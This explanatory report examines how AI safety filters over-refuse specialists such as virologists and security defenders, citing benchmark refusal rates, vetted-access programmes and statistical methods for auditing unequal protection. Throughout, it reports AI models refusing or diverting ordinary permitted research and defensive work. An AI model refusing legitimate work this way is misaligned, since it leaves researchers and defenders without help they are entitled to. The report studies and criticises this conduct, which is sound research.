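Filters meant to stop misuse can also block specialists, such as virologists, whose normal work resembles it. These specialists are a subgroup defined by a rare use of the system rather than by a demographic trait. If an age check misclassifies an adult as a teenager, the adult can usually correct the error with a passport, but a virologist has no equally simple way to show that her question is about a vaccine and not a weapon. In tests from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused more than half of a set of harmless protein-design requests. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of them, and it refused openly harmful requests just as reliably as the other two models.

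### Why expert work resembles misuse

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Computer security has the same problem. According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), a request to scan a private codebase for vulnerabilities may come from a tester or from someone planning a break-in. A doctor may need to know which dose of a drug is fatal. A researcher who wants a chatbot to sort extremist recruitment posts has to paste them in, which can set off a filter as counter-speech does.

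*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help with security work, using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none of those about reading logs. The researchers counted vague or evasive help as refusal, so these rates may be somewhat high.

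Campbell and colleagues emphasise vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. But these rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals involved requests without them. In the same study, a classifier that used only the listed words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance (0.572, where 0.5 is chance), while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have learned to avoid anything close in meaning to an attack, which includes much of a defender's work.

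The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. A chatbot can't check these claims from the conversation, which is some reason to ignore them but not to treat them as warning signs.

### How averages hide specialists

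Suppose specialists send 0.02% of a chatbot's requests and the chatbot refuses 30% of those. They add only 0.006 percentage points to its overall refusal rate:

0.02% × 30% = 0.006%

That still amounts to 6,000 refusals in every 100 million requests. If the chatbot also refuses 0.5% of everyone else's harmless requests, its overall refusal rate is about 0.506%. Refusing none of the specialists' requests would lower the rate to 0.500%, and refusing all of them would raise it to 0.520%. A developer who reports the rate to one decimal place would publish 0.5% in all three cases.

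A reported improvement can be just as uninformative. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for biology and security, for general use. At launch, Fable 5's classifier diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. This caused a backlash among AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%.

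Anthropic expected the change to help with everyday health questions, education and clinical tasks. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research. If the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, 100 of them from professional researchers, an 85% fall would leave 150 diverted, which could include all 100 from the researchers.

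The rules developers write can even penalize specialists for doing rare work. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes judging security requests by five properties, including how often legitimate users are likely to make them. This is sensible for common tasks, but a rare speciality will score low on that property however valuable its work is.

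Even a low refusal rate can stop a lot of work when an AI agent carries out a long task, because one refusal may end the whole run. If each run takes 20 requests and the model refuses 3% of requests at random, about 46% of runs will fail. In practice, refusals probably cluster in certain projects, so fewer runs would fail overall, but some projects might never finish.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

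Ordinary traffic contains too few specialist requests for a reliable estimate of how often filters block them, so researchers write test requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential early tests. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that are plainly safe but share surface features with dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench extended this approach to 80,000 prompts. Such tests also need harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

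A general test provides little information about expert work, and later tests focus on particular fields. CyberSecEval 2 measures false refusals on synthetic security challenges. Forbidden Science tested four models with questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

*RefusalBench* contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applies the same task to three targets: an ordinary human protein, a target from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and either a toxin or a target from an organism under especially strict controls. One harmless request is to design a molecule that binds to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target. Keeping the task the same within each set lets researchers separate the effect of the target from that of the task.

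Weidener and colleagues sent each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. They also sent 15 openly harmful requests, which they have not published, to check that the models refuse what they should. The table shows refusal rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Toxins and tightly controlled organisms | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
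| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues rank the models by subtracting the first column from the second, which puts Grok 4.20 on top with 0.787 out of 1. This treats every refusal in the second column as correct, but those requests describe legitimate research, such as designing a molecule that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antitoxin. A good filter should let through the specialists who do this work. Judged on the openly harmful requests instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro arguably did better than Grok, because it refused nearly all of them and still helped with most of the research on dangerous targets.

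The refusals of Claude models seem to come largely from a standard filter rather than the model's reasoning about each case. The judges attributed 99.8% of them to the same reason, safety policy. Refusal rates also varied widely by task, apparently because the filter reacted to the act of designing a protein, whatever the protein was. For ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They also refused every request to make a protein more stable, though the test included only three.

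Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.5. Weidener and colleagues stress that detection of risky requests did not improve, but Opus 4.5 already refused all of them, which left no room for improvement on this test. The test also uses plain requests, so it can't show whether the newer safeguards are better at recognising dangerous tasks that an attacker has disguised.

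### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

OR-Bench found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, across 32 models. The published *RefusalBench* rates show a similar pattern. The rank correlation between refusing openly harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is about 0.82 across the 19 models, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. (Four of the 19 are Claude models, so one company's policy has a large influence on this figure.)

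A model can be safe without over-refusing, despite the correlation. Seven models refused every openly harmful request. One of them, Grok, refused only 3.0% of harmless requests. The other six refused up to 91.5%, and were the only models tested that refused more than 10%. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmful and harmless requests on prompts about social groups. Newer models have therefore weakened the link in some cases, though Opus 4.7 moved the other way, and the laboratories have released newer models since these tests.

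*Safety-Flag*, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, compares general-purpose models and guard models on the same items. It uses about 200 items from each of seven existing tests, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 84.8% of the harmless items and missed 7.7% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 wrongly flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. Lower false alarm rates generally came with more misses, but Qwen2.5 32B made fewer errors of both kinds than Mistral 7B, so the trade-off isn't the same for every model.

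The guard models may raise fewer false alarms partly because they cover fewer types of harm. ShieldGemma's policy includes only four, which probably also explains many of its misses. A narrow guard may be convenient for a specialist whose field it doesn't cover, but it gives no protection in that field. The items in *Safety-Flag* are general, and most of the models are small and open, so the results are a poor guide to how a laboratory's biology filter affects biologists.

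### When a miss could be catastrophic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology filter that it expected to frustrate legitimate users. Its assessments suggested that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, including help with biological weapons. Skilled attackers also make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The filter therefore blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology.

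The threshold rule from hate speech moderation expresses this argument numerically. Under this rule, a filter should block a request when the probability of misuse exceeds *c* / (*c* + *h*), where *c* is how bad a false alarm is and *h* is how bad a miss is. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.01%, so the filter should block a request even if there is a 99.9% chance that it comes from an honest scientist.

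Sending blocked requests to a weaker model strengthens Anthropic's case, because most users still get a useful answer and *c* is smaller. Specialists benefit less, because they may need the capability the weaker model lacks.

One reply is that *h* should include only the harm that an answer adds to what an attacker could do without it. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused only one in 75 of the openly harmful requests in *RefusalBench*, so a determined attacker can find a model that is more likely to answer. That doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because such a model may not be capable. The disagreement is about how much more dangerous knowledge the best models have than others do, which outsiders have had trouble checking. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risks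 and for disclosing no independent assessment of them.

Another reply is that *c* can be large, since a refusal may delay a vaccine or leave a hospital's network open to attack. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose tools without safeguards, while defenders in ordinary organisations have to use the ones that refuse. In security, refusing to help a defender can lead to the same break-in as helping an attacker, so the case for accepting many false alarms is weaker than it is for engineered pathogens. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) accepts that defenders need the most powerful capabilities, but the company's general models still "block most cyber work".

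Anthropic says the classifier, as retrained for the August update, still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests while diverting far fewer harmless ones. If so, most of the original false alarms resulted from launching earlier and were not needed for lasting protection. An earlier launch may have justified two months of those false alarms, but it would be a poor reason to leave the filter that broad.

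Softer refusals would probably help ordinary users more than specialists. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 480 people, found that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But experts usually know the general information already and are asking for the details.

### Looser filters for vetted users

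Laboratories increasingly deal with this problem by verifying who their users are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had begun to focus less on restricting what its models do in security and more on verifying who gets access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that defenders should have broad access, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two.

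| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
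| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, controlled vulnerability research |

Both companies warn that safeguards may still block some permitted work after a specialist is approved. Anthropic's security programme also leaves its biology filters unchanged, so someone who works in both fields needs separate approval.

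Independent researchers can join the lowest tier of each programme, but the benefits differ a lot. Anthropic asks individuals for a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Those it approves get looser security filters on its most capable models, including Mythos 5.2, and it aims to decide within two days. OpenAI also requires a government ID check and, since September 2026, a hardware-backed passkey for individuals, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. But passing these checks for Daybreak Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

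The higher tiers favour established organisations. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent client work. These requirements help keep out criminals who set up a company to get access, but they also exclude legitimate firms in their first year.

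Access is more restricted in biology, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes looser filters on its main models for "vetted organizations". GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for the life sciences, is available only to eligible institutions, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) adds that these institutions need strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, for selected institutions with service agreements. There, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program through which researchers can apply to use the company's newest restricted model.

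Researchers in poorer countries face several of these obstacles together. They are less likely to have a suitable ID, money for a subscription and a security key, or an employer with the required controls. Their location may also count against them. In October, Anthropic said that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, but it named no countries. These risks are real, but even a careful security team cannot control what its government does.

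A successful vetting programme could make it harder to notice the specialists it leaves out. Suppose a programme admits 80% of specialists and cuts their refusal rate from 30% to 2%. The average refusal rate for all specialists falls to 7.6%, but the other 20% still have 30% of their requests refused. A laboratory that counted errors only among approved users would find a refusal rate of 2%.

Students are likely to be in that remaining fifth. OpenAI considers whether applicants can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a beginner will struggle to demonstrate. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but standard approval covers work on the university's own systems and independent bug hunting, and work on a competition's network may count as neither. OpenAI does allow work on any system the user has explicit permission to test. If approved, students like those in Campbell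 and colleagues' study could therefore use Daybreak Blue at a competition, but they would meet fewer refusals only with its older models.

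## How to measure unequal protection in a running system

A benchmark can show that a filter treats groups differently on prepared examples. To find out whether it also does so in service, an auditor has to count errors on real traffic, where harmful items are rare and the company usually has no record of its users' race, religion or profession. The auditor first chooses the harm and the groups, then finds out who belongs to each group, draws a sample, labels it, estimates and compares the error rates, and repeats the audit as the system changes.

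### Choosing the harm and the groups

Measuring unequal protection requires a more specific question than "Is the filter fair?" A workable question names one harm, one decision and one kind of error, as in "What share of threats against Muslims does the filter let through?"

The smallest gap worth acting on determines how many items an audit needs. An auditor needs about 200 harmful items from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% recall at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% takes about 680 from each group. An auditor who fixes the groups and the gap before seeing any data can't later report only the comparisons that came out well.

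### Finding out who belongs to which group

Sometimes the item itself reveals the group, as when a post names the people it attacks. If the groups consist of users, the simplest method is to ask them. But those who answer may not be typical, because a user who fears deportation, or who hasn't told their family that they are gay, has good reason to leave the question blank. The auditor can partly check for this by comparing how often the filter flags people who answered and people who didn't. If the rates differ a lot, the people who answered don't represent the other users well.

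In the United States the usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. Financial regulators have relied on it because US law generally bars lenders from recording applicants' race, except for mortgages. The formula is

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

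Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.01% of the country's White residents and 0.03% of its Black residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for White and 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a two-in-three chance of being Black.

The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live, which isn't quite true because relatives often live near each other. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *ℓBISG* that the US Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames that occur at least 100 times. For rarer names, the method can use only the neighbourhood. The few racial categories also put people of Chinese and Indian descent into one group. Most other countries have no such tables.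 Chasalow and colleagues replaced them with lists of typical names, which a language model can write, and accurately inferred Lebanese voters' religious sects.

Many auditors then assign each person to the most likely group, which adds another error. When Chasalow and colleagues did this with Florida's voters, they overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead cut the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared North Carolina voters' stated race with the results of a version of the method that also uses first names. That version classed 32% of Black voters as White (140,072 of 433,825).

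Mistakes like these usually make a gap look smaller, because each group now contains members of the other. Chasalow and colleagues show that, with two groups in one area,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "White" people who are Black − share of "Black" people who are White)

where the quotation marks refer to the assigned labels. Among North Carolina's Black and White voters, the two shares are about 11% and 23%, so a true gap of 20 points would look like one of about 13.

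The formula holds only if a person's name makes no difference to the outcome once race and neighbourhood are known. Otherwise the measured gap can also be too large. Xin and colleagues estimated car insurance prices by postcode, age and sex, and found that Black voters would pay $2.66 a month more than White voters when grouped by stated race, but $3.42 more when grouped by inferred race. The method identifies Black people most reliably in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which may be where prices differ most. According to *STRATA* (2025), the method often classifies minority residents of affluent areas as White, and such errors have distorted estimates of racial gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. An audit of a toxicity filter could similarly overstate the gap if the Black users the method identifies are also the most likely to write in African American English.

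Using probabilities of race instead of assigning labels can still give biased estimates. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that the standard estimate is biased unless race makes no difference to the outcome once surname, address and other recorded facts are known. That condition comes close to assuming there is no gap. Chasalow and colleagues recommend a newer method, which assumes instead that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race and address are known. That assumption is reasonable for a filter that never receives users' names, but less so for a chatbot that stores them.

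Dialect detectors infer a person's group from their text. Several early studies of toxicity filters relied on a 2016 model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, which used tweet locations to learn which words were more common in neighbourhoods with many Black residents. This kind of detector finds people who write in the dialect, so it misses Black users who write in standard English. Language detectors are more accurate, but they make more errors on short messages, messages that mix languages, and languages in an unfamiliar script. If a guard model also makes more errors on these messages, an audit that sorts traffic by detected language could miss some of the guard model's worst errors.

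### How many items an audit needs

The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of harmful items in the sample, however many harmless ones surround them. For 95% confidence,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of harmful items)

A recall of 61%, roughly what OpenAI published for abuse images tagged as Black, has a margin of about 10 points either way if the test set contained 100 such images and about 3 points if it contained 1,000. A gap between two groups is less certain still. If recall is 85% in one group and 75% in another, with 100 harmful items from each, the gap is 10 points with a margin of 11. (The formula treats items as independent, so 50 copies of one post should not count as 50 items.)

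Finding even 100 harmful items from one subgroup can take a lot of labor. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and the subgroup accounts for 5% of traffic, the auditor can expect one harmful item from the subgroup in every 200,000 items, or 100 in 20 million. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to check all 20 million.

If the auditor can identify the subgroup in advance, sampling only from it cuts the 20 million to one million. In a similar example from *ProxyGuard* (2026), a group makes up 2% of records, so an auditor may have to screen about 25,000 records to find 500 members. A random audit of 5,000 records would include only about 100.

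### Checking what the filter let through

The auditor can save much more work by using the filter's scores. Harmful items are more common at high scores, so the auditor checks a larger share of the high-scoring items and then weights each result by the number of items it represents. The table shows invented data for one month of posts from one subgroup.

| Score | Posts | Checked | Harmful posts found | Each checked post represents | Estimated harmful posts |
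|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (blocked) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Just below it | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Far below it | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

These figures suggest that the filter caught 600 of 800 harmful posts, a recall of 75%. But it may have missed many more among the posts in the last row, where the random check found none. When a random check of *n* items finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). Here that means up to 3,000 harmful posts among the ten million, which would lower recall to 16%.

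An auditor who skipped the low-scoring posts would report 75% recall no matter how many misses those posts contained. If the auditor checked 300,000 of them and found no misses, that would limit the hidden misses to about 100 and put recall at 67% or more, ignoring the uncertainty in the other two rows.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, runs a system of this kind every day, which its engineers describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The chance that the system samples a post is proportional to

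views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection, and new posts without a score are assigned a typical score. For three policies, samples drawn using the scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples of the same size drawn using views alone. Favouring high scores too strongly can widen the margin of error. In a simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few low-scoring violations then counted for a very large number of posts.

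The method is weakest where a filter protects a group badly. If abuse of that group tends to get low scores, the auditor samples little of it. Weighting still makes the estimate correct on average, but any single estimate may be far off. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested score-based sampling on ordinary classification tasks and found that it could do slightly worse than random sampling when the scores were a poor guide to errors. In that case, dividing the data into sections first and using the scores within each one did better than random sampling, although on another dataset the combination did worse than scores alone. The paper's method gives each section labels in proportion to its size, which suits an overall error rate, but an auditor comparing groups should label more than a proportional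 share from the small ones.

Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break a rule. Prevalence shows how much harm users still see, but it leaves out posts that the filter blocked before anyone saw them. To calculate recall, the auditor has to add a sample of blocked items, as in the first row of the table. Outsiders usually can't do this. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, notes that samples of public posts leave out deleted ones.

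Companies that could measure unequal protection seldom publish the results. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) attributes the lack of public evidence partly to the risk that publishing it would help people evade the systems.

### When the labels are wrong

Language models have made large samples affordable. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. Rare harms leave very little room for error, however. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and the labeller wrongly marks one harmless item in 1,000, about half of everything it marks is a mistake. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction:

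true prevalence = (measured prevalence − labeller's false alarm rate) ÷ (labeller's recall − labeller's false alarm rate)

An audit of unequal protection needs human checks to estimate both of the labeller's error rates separately for each group. Suppose 0.1% of posts are harmful in each of two dialects, and the labeller catches 90% of them in both, but it wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts as harmful in one dialect and 0.2% in the other. The measured rates of harmful posts will be 0.19% and 0.29%, even though the true rates are equal. A recall audit would count those false alarms as abuse that the filter missed. The company might then lower the filter's threshold for the second dialect and block more of its harmless posts.

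The direction of the error depends on the model. Kath and colleagues describe research in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 labelled too many. Having several models vote helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. All four models that Wang and Song tested mislabelled the same 26 sentences, when chance alone would have produced about three such overlaps. Most of the 26 were general insults, which the models labelled as hate speech but the test does not.

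The best protection is for people to check every low-scoring item the model marks as harmful, plus a random sample of those it passes. In the earlier example, a model with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly mark about 300 of 300,000 low-scoring posts, few enough for people to review. The reviewers should include people who know the dialect or belong to the group concerned, given how much annotators' backgrounds affect their labels.

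### Paired prompts and real traffic

A paired-prompt test, which changes only the group signal in an input, avoids several of these difficulties. Nobody has to infer a real person's race, and the tester supplies the harmful messages instead of searching millions of messages for them.

Pairs also give more precise results from the same number of items. Suppose that in 1,000 harmful pairs, a filter misses only the version about women in 45 pairs and only the version about men in 15. The gap in miss rates is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Two unrelated samples of 1,000 items each, with miss rates of 13% and 10%, would give the same gap with a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

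Since everything else stays the same, a consistent difference must come from the changed words, but those words may convey more than the group they are meant to signal. *Lakisha* and *Emily* may differ in apparent class as well as race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of software that screens job applications, cites research showing that names common among highly educated mothers signal race less strongly. Names can also suggest a region or a period of immigration. A test should therefore use many names for each group and check that the result doesn't depend on a few of them.

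Paired tests can't show how many people a gap affects, because a filter might react strongly to a phrase that hardly anyone writes. They also keep the wording fixed, which removes real differences in how groups write. An audit of real traffic includes those differences, so it can show who gets blocked, but not whether the cause is the group's name, its dialect or the subjects it writes about. An auditor who wants to repair a filter needs both methods, because paired tests can help find the cause of the errors that the audit reveals.

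Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They compared male with female names, and White with Black, Asian and Hispanic names, across six models and millions of conversations. They used another language model to check whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

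The same model can give different replies to the same person, so some of these pairs arise by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes (medicine for Mary, nursing for John) from the rate of ordinary ones. For gender, the result was below 0.1% over random English prompts but above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. They found no statistically significant difference in the quality of replies, such as their accuracy. The judging model's ratings agreed well with people's on gender but less well on race, so the results for race are less reliable.

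The study measured stereotypes, but the same replay would work for refusals. It requires no records of users' race or sex. Its main limitation is that each message keeps its original author's style, so changing the name won't reveal problems with a dialect, for example. The researchers replayed only the first message, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

### Searching for groups nobody named

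An audit that checks a fixed list of categories one at a time, such as race and then gender, can miss gaps between combinations of them. For example, a filter might miss 5% of abuse aimed at Black men and at White women, but 25% of abuse aimed at Black women and at White men. If the four groups receive equal amounts of abuse, the miss rate is 15% for Black people, White people, men and women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

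Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits define 59,048 groups, counting every combination that uses at least one trait. Kearns and colleagues instead train a second model to search for the group with the worst violation, which for false alarms they measure as

share of all items that are harmless and in the group × difference between the group's false alarm rate and the overall rate

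The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst group quickly, but ordinary learning methods work reasonably well in practice. Weighting each gap by the group's share of harmless items keeps the search from selecting tiny groups whose rates are mostly noise. But it also makes a 50-point gap affecting 1% of harmless items count the same as a 5-point gap affecting 10%, so the search could easily miss small groups of specialists.

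A related method, multicalibration, checks whether a score corresponds to the same rate of harm in every group. If a filter gives a set of posts a score of 0.7, about 70% of them should be harmful, both overall and within each of a very large number of overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues showed in 2018 how to achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and a range of scores that don't match the actual share of harmful posts, then correcting those scores. A shared threshold then represents about the same risk for everyone, although error rates can still differ between groups.

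Both methods need a list of recorded traits to combine, and for kinds of use there may be none. Developers can instead cluster their logs, as in Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024. One model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and another model names the groups. Anthropic compared these groups with the flags from its safety classifiers and found false alarms on job seekers' requests about their own CVs and on combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. It also found that the classifiers missed some requests for translations of harmful text. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few users, which could hide people in rare professions whose requests safety filters often block.

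Testing many groups produces false discoveries. If an auditor tests 100 groups that the filter treats identically, at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to differ by chance. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This also makes real gaps harder to detect, because with 100 tests the margin of error on a recall of 61% measured on 100 items widens from about 10 points to 17.

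The worst group in a search also tends to look worse than it is. If 50 groups each have a true recall of 85% and 100 harmful items, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 77%. The best safeguard is to search one part of the data for gaps and then test the few worst-looking groups on the rest. A gap that persists in the second part is probably real, and its estimated size is no longer exaggerated by selecting the most extreme results.

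### Repeating the audit

An audit describes a system on a particular date, but developers later retrain models, move thresholds and rewrite policies, and users change how they write. Pinterest's system alerts an engineer when the weekly figures change by more than chance would explain, typically about 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Changes within a subgroup are harder to detect because the sample is smaller. With a sample one-twentieth the size, the smallest detectable change is about 4.5 times as large, so a limit of 6% becomes about 27%.

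Outsiders can't see a system's user traffic, but they can send it the same inputs repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that did this, AI Watchman, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It used 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page every two weeks and sending the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. The text is encyclopaedic, so nearly every refusal is a false alarm. It also stays the same, so a change in the refusal rate can't come from a change in the inputs.

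In the data up to September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The averages again hid large differences. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China. GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, and GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

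These jumps are based on few pages. Each topic had only about ten, so the change on Israel is roughly four more refusals, and the rise for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of GPT-4.1's requests 100 times. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. But it also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, a page it had never refused in the regular checks. A single run can miss a refusal that most users would get.

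The stated reasons for refusing were also unreliable. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in nearly 70% of its refusals, yet it repeated hundreds of longer pages. Dai and colleagues suggest that public controversy may have prompted the changes on Israel and abortion, but their only evidence is the timing. AI Watchman is better at detecting changes than explaining them. It also covers only harmless text on different subjects, so it can't detect misses or show whether a model refuses some users more than others.

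### What the law allows and requires

European law makes it hard to collect the data for such audits. The EU's data protection law forbids companies from processing data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex, age and language are not on that list. The AI Act originally created an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias, but content filters and chatbot refusals are not among the Act's high-risk uses.

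The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments formally known as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this part of the Act. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The European Commission had proposed opening the exception to companies that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the final version as an extended legal basis for processing sensitive data when "strictly necessary" to detect and reduce bias.

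The exception now has its own article, 4a, with strict conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a company may use sensitive data only if it can't achieve the same result effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A company should find this easier to show for an audit of real traffic than for a laboratory test, because tests with synthetic users can't show whom a filter blocks in real use. The article permits audits but does not oblige the owner of a content filter to run one. The amendments also postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report accuracy by language, but not by race or religion.

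New York City has gone further and made audits compulsory, though only for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use software that scores or ranks candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two:

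impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

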